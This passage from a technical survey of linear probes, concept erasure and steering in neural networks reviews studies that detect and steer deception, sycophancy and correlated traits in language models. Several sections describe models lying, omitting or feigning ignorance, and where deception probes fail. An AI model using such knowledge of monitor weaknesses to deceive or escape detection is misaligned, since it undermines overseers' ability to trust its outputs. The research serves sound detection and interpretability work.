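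Score correlation is thus nearly a second measurement of transfer, and computing it this way requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Geometry of Lies*. In their tests of deception directions, R² was 0.67 for score correlation and 0.41 for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a strong linear relation in eight conditions across different models, layers and concepts, and also in data built to violate the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

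### General directions first

Stratified INLP, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced to separate general from specific directions, works from the broadest group of domains to the narrowest:

1. Run INLP on all domains together, for five directions.
2. Do the same for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, for three more.
3. Do the same for definitional, empirical and fictional statements, for six more.
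4. In what remains, extract four directions for each domain separately.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on insider-trading examples. Later general directions were also accurate across domains. Most directions from the last step were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues chose the numbers of directions rather than measuring them. The count of shared directions also varies within the paper, adding up to 14 in the main text and 22 in one appendix caption, while another appendix caption gives 21. INLP makes the directions orthogonal by construction, but two scores that both predict the same label well must be correlated, so the five general directions are not five independent truth signals. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure and say they chose it because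 it yields several accurate, orthogonal directions.

"Domain-specific" here means specific after the general directions have gone. A variation on the two-domain example shows how much this matters. Suppose truth moves activations along (2, 1) in domain A and along (1, 2) in domain B, with equal noise in every direction. The patterns overlap, with a cosine of 0.8, and each domain's best probe points along its own pattern. The first search then determines what the second direction means:

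| First search | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | (1, 1): reads both | (1, −1): reads A correctly and B backwards |
| A alone | (2, 1): reads both | (−1, 2): reads only B |
| B alone | (1, 2): reads both | (2, −1): reads only A |

If ten domains all overlap equally, removing their joint direction leaves patterns whose pairwise cosine is −0.11. A probe for one domain would then score slightly below chance on the others, even if it had transferred well before the removal. Stratified INLP also keeps removing shared directions until little cross-domain information is left, so the poor transfer of the remaining directions is partly a result of the procedure itself.

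Ying and colleagues do not report running the procedure in reverse, removing single-domain directions first. That would test whether the division into general and specific directions comes from the activations or from the order of removal. The first direction for definitional statements would not look specific, because it would be an ordinary probe, and ordinary probes transfer well among plain statements.

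Training a joint probe after removing the single-domain directions would be more informative. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting a signal that those directions had missed. Failure would be harder to interpret, because removing A's direction and then B's leaves nothing in both two-domain examples, although the domains share a signal in only one of them.

### Erasing one domain and steering with the rest

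In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of plain statement at a time, then trained new probes. Accuracy fell to chance on the erased kind and stayed nearly perfect within the others. They take this as evidence of domain-specific directions.

The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the domains' truth patterns point in different directions, which can be true even of patterns that overlap heavily. LEACE changes activations only along the erased domain's mean difference, the vector between its mean activations for true and false statements. This subtracts a multiple of that vector from another domain's mean difference, leaving a nonzero remainder unless the two are parallel.

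Transfer between the remaining domains gives stronger evidence. After an erasure, some probes still transferred to certain domains but failed on others, and the failures depended on which domain was missing. A single pattern common to all domains could not produce this, because erasing it once would remove it from every domain.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that explains the transfer results by assigning capacity to subspaces shared by different groups of domains. Most of the capacity went to groups of three to six domains. However, the fit has a built-in bias towards sharing, because it penalises total capacity and the penalty for a subspace is the same whether one domain uses it or six do.

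The steering test used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. It paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07 on average, which reduces those odds by about 7 percent. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

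Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. But they point out that their test favours directions from factual data sets. The specific direction for sycophancy also did more harm than the general one, and they report no comparison with random directions. They used probe weights as steering vectors, and Sadeghi and Becker had found that the best truthfulness probes steer much less effectively than mean differences. The general direction may therefore have failed partly because of the type of vector.

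### Truth, polarity and task

Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a plane spanned by two directions, g and h. The direction g tracks truth in every statement, while h tracks truth in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones. If g and h are orthogonal, the truth pattern is g + h for affirmative statements and g − h for negated ones, and the dot product of the two patterns is |g|² − |h|². This is negative when h is longer than g, so a probe along the affirmative pattern then scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

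This plane may exist only at one stage of the model's processing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, h explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and g about 10 percent. Each explained about 33 percent at layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had analysed, and g dominated by the middle layers. Correspondingly, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near zero on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers.

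Even the later direction did not cover every judgement of correctness. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse on two operations, and worse still on three.

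The probes also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of only presenting it, the new probes for simple facts were almost orthogonal to the old ones. The ordinary cosine is weak evidence that the signal differed, for the reasons above. The old probes' loss of accuracy on the new activations in some layers is more direct evidence. The question also improved some transfer, and with it in the prompt, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic averaged 0.96 on simple facts.

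Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that control the model's answers. A truth cone contains all mixtures of a set of orthogonal vectors with no negative weights. Gradient descent finds vectors that turn "No" into "Yes" when added to false statements and "Yes" into "No" when removed from true ones, with little effect on unrelated text. Yu and colleagues then tested random mixtures by ablation:

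| Model | 1 direction | 2 directions | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |

Each figure is the share of truthful answers that became untruthful. The larger models evidently have several orthogonal directions that can flip an answer. But the method requires the directions to be orthogonal, so this does not establish that the models represent truth in several independent ways. A direction for answering "Yes" could also meet both main training targets.

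Truth and falsehood need not be opposite directions in the activations. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad that replaces the yes/no probe with a classifier for more than two classes, which can give true and false statements separate vectors.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A model can state a falsehood without lying, and it can deceive by leaving something out, so a truth direction is not necessarily a deception direction. Also, in many deception data sets the model is instructed to deceive, whereas deployed models may deceive without being told to.

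*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive. At layer 35, the mean-difference directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random vectors. By the 1 − ρ² rule, projecting out one setting's direction would leave 73 percent of the other's squared length for fabrication and 81 percent for omission. The deception directions from the two settings therefore share a component but aren't the same.

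Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive cases) on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 percent on spontaneous deception, compared with 93 percent for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on instructed deception to distinguish types of lie correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

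Steering worked across settings too. The table gives average deception scores from 0 to 100, as rated by another language model:

| Prompts and type of deception | Unsteered | Instructed direction, subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
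| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 if told to deceive, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 if told to deceive, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

On instructed prompts, Luikham subtracted directions when the model was told to deceive and added them when it was told to be honest. The instructed directions generally had larger effects, except for omission on spontaneous prompts. These results are evidence for a shared component that influences behaviour, at least in this one model.

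*Representations in Motion* (2026) tracks a model's activations across layers when the model answers honestly, lies successfully, or tries to lie and fails. Failed lies resembled successful ones along a direction that separates honest from lying instructions, but they resembled honest answers along a direction that separates successful from failed lies. They resembled neither along a true–false direction. A classifier using all three directions across the layers identified the response type 90 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. These results suggest at least two separate signals, one for the deceptive context and one for whether the lie succeeds.

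### Different types of lie

If deception had a single direction, the choice of training prompt would have little effect on a probe's performance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, mostly to see which choices affected performance. The model processed the same factual statement under an honest and a deceptive system prompt, and each probe learned to tell which prompt the model had been given. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7 percent. The share for prompts was almost the same in Llama 3.3 70B.

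They then compared a standard pair of prompts with pairs written for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Over ten data sets, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each data set raised it to 0.797. The score rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on a test of lying under pressure, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on lies that the prompt explicitly requested.

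The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because Natarajan and colleagues picked each specialised probe after seeing its test result. They describe the figure as a ceiling. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that probes matched to a type of deception often help when that type is known beforehand. This supports the idea that several detectors can be useful, but different prompts can also make probes pick up different surface features of the same deception signal.

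In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied the type of lie instead of the prompts. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration and tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced. The type of lie that worked best for training depended on the test set and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never best.

The probes failed most clearly on a test in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, five types of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way from a direct fabrication.

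A simpler explanation is the wording of the replies. In the Llama-3.3-70B version of the test, Al Zami and colleagues counted 125 denials of knowledge among 139 lies, but 135 among 2,000 honest answers. Classifying replies as lies when they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that scores "I don't know" as honest would therefore perform far below chance, regardless of how the model represents the lie.

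Moustafa and colleagues found that INLP-based probes performed much like ordinary ones, and inferred that the deception signal is partly spread over several dimensions. Accuracy that remains after INLP can't establish this, because INLP can leave part of a one-dimensional signal behind.

### Comparisons with random directions

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by testing only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested two kinds of direction on them:

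- A persona direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones.
- The knowledge direction compares the same scripted denial after questions that the model can answer and after questions that nobody can answer.

They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The table shows the 97.5th percentile of the random scores, which a real direction should exceed:

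| Model | Random directions, 97.5th percentile | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

Some random directions score above an AUROC of 0.72, even though chance is 0.5. On all of Llama's replies, which also differ in wording, the 97.5th percentile for random directions was 0.926. Large differences in wording probably shift the activations so much that the shift shows up along many random directions.

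The knowledge direction passed the test on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Qwen, and the Gemma test had just 34 lies. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well on Llama, at 0.779. The lies and honest denials were also answers to different questions, so the direction may respond to the type of question instead of the model's knowledge.

On Llama, persona directions were more useful across different kinds of lie. One with additional roles about denying knowledge had an average transfer score of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single data set. It also beat directions built from random characters. On Qwen, it scored 0.453, below the single-set probes at 0.559. Adding the knowledge direction made no clear difference to overall transfer on Llama but raised the score on identically worded replies from 0.721 to 0.787. This suggests at least two useful signals,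 one for the manner of a deceptive character and one related to whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

Adding training data did not always produce a better general direction. When Al Zami and colleagues pooled ten families of role-play questions, the average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. A high AUROC also did not guarantee that a detector would catch most lies with few false positives. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest answers in each data set, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies.

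### Reading a concept without driving behaviour

The best token position for detecting deception can differ from the best one for steering it. In Luikham's experiments, probes for spontaneous deception worked well on the response but had a balanced accuracy of only 53 percent at the last token of the prompt, even though directions computed at that token were the most effective for steering. Subtracting the spontaneous deception direction computed there made 86 percent of fabricated responses honest, and subtracting the instructed deception direction made 97 percent honest, compared with an average of 35 percent for random directions.

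At that token the model has not yet written anything deceptive, so a probe may have little to detect, even if a change there can alter the answer. A probe on the response may detect traces of a decision the model has already made.

The features most aligned with a truth probe can also differ from those that most affect the model's answer at a single position. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the truth probe of Bürger's team in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weight vector, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both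 rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap is partly due to selection, since the shared features were chosen in part for their effect on the output. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 percent.

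A feature's alignment with the probe's weight vector does not account for how active the feature is, much as ordinary cosine similarity does not account for how much activations vary in each direction. Features selected for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the features most closely aligned with the probe. So some of the gap between detecting a concept and changing the model's answers comes from choosing features by the probe's weights alone, without using the activation data.

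Even the effective features did not specifically control honesty. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without improving accuracy.

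## Style and other correlated traits: one at a time or together

Friendly replies often agree with the user, so steering a model along a direction for warmth may also change how readily it agrees. The directions for two traits can overlap because the traits occur together in the examples, or because the model represents them with similar patterns. The remedy depends on which of these causes the overlap.

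### Overlap that comes from the examples

Suppose an activation is (a, w), where a is +1 if a reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and w is +1 if the reply is warm and −1 if it is cold. Each trait has its own coordinate, so the two traits' patterns are orthogonal. Half the replies agree, and 80 percent of those are warm. Of the replies that disagree, 80 percent are cold.

Warm replies then agree more often than cold ones, so the mean difference is (1.2, 2) for warmth, instead of (0, 2), and (2, 1.2) for agreement. The cosine between these vectors is 0.88, even though the model in this example represents the two traits completely separately.

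The simplest remedy is to collect examples in which only the style varies. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) did this for warmth in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. For each of 1,000 prompts, they had language models write five replies, from very cold to very warm, which had to keep the same facts, advice, certainty and degree of agreement. Subtracting the average activation for the very cold replies from the average for the very warm ones gives a warmth vector that the content should not affect.

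Even careful matching can leave some traits correlated. Cold replies tend to be short, and word count still predicted warmth after attempts to control for length, so the warmth vector may partly measure length. It also still pointed in a similar direction to the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which came from a different data set. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples show both traits, although each set was meant to capture only one.

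### Steering warmth and sycophancy

They wanted a model that is warm without being sycophantic, as a chatbot used for therapy should be. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the answer that displayed each trait:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
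| Both, by adding in joint coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting joint coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, while adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it alone can't explain this asymmetry. One reason may be that sycophancy was already close to its maximum. Even the best combination left the model much less warm than it was without steering.

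The joint coordinates come from a change of basis. If the columns of a matrix U are the steering vectors, scaled to length 1, the coordinates of an activation x are

f(x) = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx.

This splits x into a weighted sum of the steering vectors and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The weights are the coordinates. To steer, one changes the weights and adds the parts back together. Camacho and colleagues use the same joint formula for scores, and it separates z from n exactly in the truth-and-style example.

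Ogasawara and colleagues prove that setting these coordinates to chosen values gives the same result in any order. Setting one coordinate leaves the others and the remainder unchanged, so a second change can't undo the first.

The ordinary way of setting traits one after another lacks this property. Suppose we want truth at +1 and style at 0 in the truth-and-style example, and we move each activation along one loading at a time until its score on that loading has the desired value:

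| Method | Truth first | Style first |
|---|---|---|
| One loading at a time | ((1 − n)/2, (n − 1)/2) | (1, −z/2) |
| Joint coordinates | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

When scores are set one loading at a time, the second step changes the score that the first step set. If truth is set first, its score ends at (1 − n)/2 instead of 1, and if style is set first, its score doesn't stay at 0. Two overlapping projections have the same problem, because removing a trait means setting its score to zero.

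The order in which fixed vectors are added doesn't matter, because x + u + v equals x + v + u. The change of basis doesn't affect addition either, because by the paper's formulas, adding 0.5 to the warmth coordinate adds 0.5 times the original warmth vector to the activation. The paper credits the separation of the two traits for the rise in warmth from 30.0 to 42.0, but the rise must have another cause, perhaps a different step size.

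Order independence also doesn't mean that the traits stop interfering. Ogasawara and colleagues tested five pairs of traits with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the strength of the other:

| Method | Average variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 |
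| Setting one at a time, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting one at a time, measured trait second | 0.36 |
| Setting joint coordinates, either order | 0.83 |

Setting the traits one at a time protects the second trait but disrupts the first. The joint method treats both equally, but its variation is 0.83, higher than the 0.67 average of the two sequential figures. Its coordinates are separate in the activation, but the model's later layers can still combine them.

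The joint method's advantage also varied between models. In Llama 2, when both traits were steered at once, it gave one trait about twice the range of scores that addition did. In Qwen3-8B, the range was wider than with addition when the second trait was turned down (0.69 against 0.54) but narrower when it was turned up (0.38 against 0.62). In a test on truthfulness, toxicity and bias in Llama 3.1 8B, joint coordinates scored 1 to 5.5 points lower than setting each trait in the ordinary way.

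The joint coordinates are also more sensitive to noise when the vectors overlap. For two vectors with cosine ρ, the weight vector for each coordinate has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a cosine of 0.87, this doubles the standard deviation of noise that is equally strong in every direction. More fundamentally, the data contained hardly any examples that were warm and not sycophantic, so although a change of basis can specify that combination, we can't learn from it how the model would normally represent it.

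### Making concept vectors orthogonal together

Another approach changes the concept vectors themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start with a vector for each concept and adjust all of them together. Their training loss has one term that keeps each vector close to its concept's pattern in the activations and another that penalises any nonzero cosine between two vectors. Unlike Gram–Schmidt, this method doesn't favour the first vector.

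They tested the method on image models, using 40 labelled attributes of celebrity faces. Nearly all the overlap disappeared, while the vectors' average accuracy as detectors fell only slightly. The effect varied by attribute, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect, "young" becoming harder, and "black hair" hardly changing. A light penalty slightly improved average detection, and a very heavy one made it much worse.

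This approach worked well in a test with artificial marks. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 percent of the training images of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it as a shortcut. They added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and to 10 percent of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector made the classifier slightly less dependent on the timestamp but considerably less accurate on clean images. Removing the orthogonalized vector worked well on both measures.

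The original timestamp vector was a mean difference. The box was 40 percentage points more common in images with a timestamp, so the vector included 40 percent of the box's average effect. An orthogonality penalty can remove this unwanted part because the box and the timestamp are different objects that merely occur together. The same penalty would distort patterns that really overlap.

### Estimating two subspaces at once

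Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, first proposed in 2023 to use both labels when removing a concept. INLP's probe can pick up features of the main task. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) gives the main task a chance to claim those features first:

1. Train one probe for the unwanted concept and one for the main task at the same time, with orthogonal weight vectors.
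2. Project the main-task vector out of a temporary copy of the activations and train both probes again. Repeat until no main-task direction is left.
3. Take the current vector for the unwanted concept and project it out of the real activations.
4. Start again, and stop when no direction for the unwanted concept is left.

JSE accepts a direction only if it predicts its own label better than a constant guess and better than it predicts the other label. JSE still uses deflation, but both labels therefore influence what it removes. Swapping the inner and outer loops made little difference in the paper's tests.

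Holstege and colleagues used photographs in which the type of bird or the hair colour was the main task, and the background or the person's sex was the unwanted concept. They varied how often the two labels matched in the training data and tested on data with no correlation. The table gives the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of labels:

| Method | Birds, 50% matching | Birds, 90% matching | Faces, 50% matching | Faces, 90% matching |
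|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| INLP | 87.4% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 57.4% |
| LEACE | 87.6% | 61.1% | 82.5% | 59.6% |
| JSE | 87.6% | 87.8% | 80.9% | 74.4% |

At 50 percent, the labels are uncorrelated and all the methods do about equally well. At 90 percent, INLP does no better than leaving the background in, and LEACE does worse.

JSE was less successful at separating style from content in text. The main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted style was a pair of exclamation marks at the end. On BERT's activations, JSE performed about as well as LEACE. As the share of matching labels rose from 50 to 90 percent, JSE's accuracy rose from 87 to 94 percent for one combination where the labels matched and fell from 82 to 63 percent for one where they didn't. The classifier was evidently still using the punctuation. Holstege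 and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT.

In another test, they trained BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to use them. Removing the punctuation concept should then have made no difference to accuracy, but every method except JSE lowered it.

JSE's main weakness is that it assumes the two probes are orthogonal. The artificial data in the paper satisfy this assumption because each concept has its own coordinate. In the truth-and-style example, the best probes meet at 135 degrees, so JSE would have to make at least one of them less accurate to keep them orthogonal.

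### Hidden overall, readable within each class

When the bird and background labels matched in 90 percent of examples, applying LEACE left the classifier with 91 and 95 percent accuracy on the two rare combinations of bird and background, but only 61 and 79 percent on the two common ones. Without any removal, the classifier was more accurate on the common combinations.

The warmth example shows why. If LEACE removes warmth from (a, w), it leaves (a − 0.6w, 0). The first coordinate then has these values:

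| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Disagrees | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Warm and cold replies now both average zero, as linear erasure requires. To achieve this, LEACE has moved the two common combinations, warm agreement and cold disagreement, from 2 apart in this coordinate to 0.8 apart, so a little noise makes them hard to distinguish. The rare combinations have moved further apart.

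Warmth is also still perfectly readable to anyone who knows whether the reply agrees. Among agreeing replies, warm ones have a value of 0.4 and cold ones 1.6. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage and prove that it is unavoidable when the two labels are correlated. The covariance between an activation and the unwanted label is the sum of two parts:

- the average covariance within each class of the main task
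- the covariance that arises because the classes have different average activations and different rates of the unwanted label.

Linear erasure makes the two parts sum to zero. If the main task is still readable from the class averages, the second part isn't zero, so the first part must cancel it. In the warmth example, the parts are −0.384 and +0.384.

He and colleagues looked for conditional leakage in 19,237 chest X-rays. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88 percent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. After LEACE, two common checks suggested that the edit had worked. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and an attacker with new images detected tubes less well (0.804) than someone who knew only the diagnosis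 (0.886).

Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. Nonlinear classifiers accounted for most of this, but a linear one reached 0.606. To check whether estimation error alone explained this, He and colleagues also fitted LEACE to the released data. Linear attackers then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses.

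The leakage was even larger for 85 pairs of face attributes in four image models, with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE. These results are weaker evidence about the conflict between correlated labels, because most pairs were weakly correlated and most of the leakage was nonlinear. In one model, linear attackers had an average AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most correlated third.

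Subtracting what each example's label predicts can make the problem worse. If the activation contains only agreement, a, it reveals nothing about warmth among replies that agree. Subtracting what the warmth label, w, predicts turns the activation into a − 0.6w, which reveals warmth perfectly. He and colleagues measured this effect in the X-rays, where this kind of subtraction raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original data.

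### Protecting the main task during removal

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, a linear erasure method that removes all covariance with the unwanted label while leaving covariance with the task label unchanged. Of the many projections that do this, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. In tests on biographies and on toxic text in several languages, it preserved performance better when the task and the unwanted concept were strongly correlated.

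In the warmth example, SPLINCE turns each activation into (a − 0.6w)/0.64 times the vector (1, 0.6). This is the number LEACE leaves, rescaled and placed along a different direction. This restores the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies, but conditional leakage remains, since anyone who knows a can still calculate w.

The SPLINCE paper points out that linear classifiers retrained without a penalty make identical predictions after LEACE and SPLINCE, because both methods remove the same direction. Retrained classifiers on the X-rays differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE should therefore help most when the activations feed into something that isn't retrained, such as the later layers of a language model. The paper reports this kind of benefit in most of the language models it tested, where SPLINCE was better at preserving the ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to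 after gender bias had been reduced.

He and colleagues propose removing the unwanted concept within each class of the main task instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, would change the activation in the warmth example to (a, 0.6a), which reveals only as much about warmth as agreement does. On the X-rays, a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 before editing, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The best attackers within each diagnosis did about equally well after either edit.

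The better edit depends on the purpose. To stop anyone from guessing the tone from the activations at all, the edit has to remove the part of the content that predicts tone. To test whether a model represents tone separately from content, the edit should leave that shared part in, and the test should compare replies with the same content.

### Dividing a layer among correlated concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tackle a related problem, how to divide a layer's variance among concepts that occur together. A separate probe for each concept would find warmth in a layer that contains only agreement, because warmth can be guessed from agreement. ICON considers all the concepts together:

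1. Run PLS with all the concept labels at once, so that each round pairs a weighted sum of labels with a weighted sum of activation coordinates and deflates both sides.
2. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight and divide the variance among them in that order with Type I sums of squares.
3. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs, and report the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

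Rane and colleagues tested ICON on image classifiers trained on simulated pictures. Of 100 possible concepts, 15 influenced the pictures, and another 60 had no influence but were correlated with one that did. They gave each method 30 concepts and 500 pictures and compared the estimated shares with the true ones, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. At the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the single output number, ordinary regression did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

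Most of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by at most 20 percent.

In the skin-cancer test, Rane and colleagues added the outline of a microscope lens to some images of melanoma. They trained ten classifiers on data in which between 0 and 90 percent of the melanoma images had the lens. Across the classifiers, the lens's share of the output, relative to all the listed concepts, rose from about 0 to 43 percent. They then took the classifier trained without lens images and tested it on images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1 percent in the last two layers, even at a correlation of 0.94, while a linear probe gave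 it up to 12 percent.

When two concepts are correlated, the data don't determine how to split the variance they share. ICON's second step assigns all of it to the concept with the larger weight, which Rane and colleagues acknowledge is a convention. Suppose a layer contains the single number a + w, where agreement (a) and warmth (w) again have a correlation of 0.6. Each uniquely explains 20 percent of the variance, and they share the other 60 percent. If agreement's weight is even slightly larger, ICON assigns 80 percent to agreement and 20 percent to warmth. A slightly different sample could reverse the figures.

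Giving shared variance to the strongest concept was usually correct in the simulation, because the 15 influential concepts were independent of one another and the 60 correlated concepts had no influence. The main exception was the label the classifier had to predict, which stood in for a hidden signal and was correlated with two of the influential concepts. The test is therefore weak evidence about how this convention would perform on a model that uses two correlated traits, as a language model may with warmth and sycophancy.

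In the same paper, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 percent accuracy, where chance was 50. ICON attributed most of the explained variance in the network's output to the person's sex and almost none to drinking. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. This supports ICON's conclusion that the network mainly used sex. But the remaining 3.3 points above chance may reflect a weak signal of drinking, and under the convention, ICON would have attributed any part of that signal that overlapped with sex to sex alone.

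For two correlated traits, it would be more informative to report what each explains alone and what they explain only together. In the example, each trait alone explains 20 percent, and the two explain the other 60 percent only together, whichever trait comes first.

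## Sequential extraction inside sparse autoencoders

The methods for truth, warmth and sycophancy all start from labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions without labels. Most SAEs identify all the directions present in an activation at once. A 2025 version instead chooses one direction, subtracts it and searches the remainder for the next, so it deflates each activation separately.

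### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few parts. Its dictionary contains many more directions than an activation has coordinates, often 4 to 25 times as many. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ,

where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the dictionary's directions, scaled to length 1, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero. Researchers guess what a direction stands for by looking at the texts or images that give it a large coefficient.

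A standard SAE computes the coefficients in one pass. Its encoder scores the activation with a weight vector for each direction and sets most of the scores to zero. A ReLU SAE drops the negative scores, and a penalty during training keeps the others small. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores. One pass is reliable only if the directions hardly overlap, because otherwise a single concept raises the scores of several directions.

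### Choose, subtract, search again

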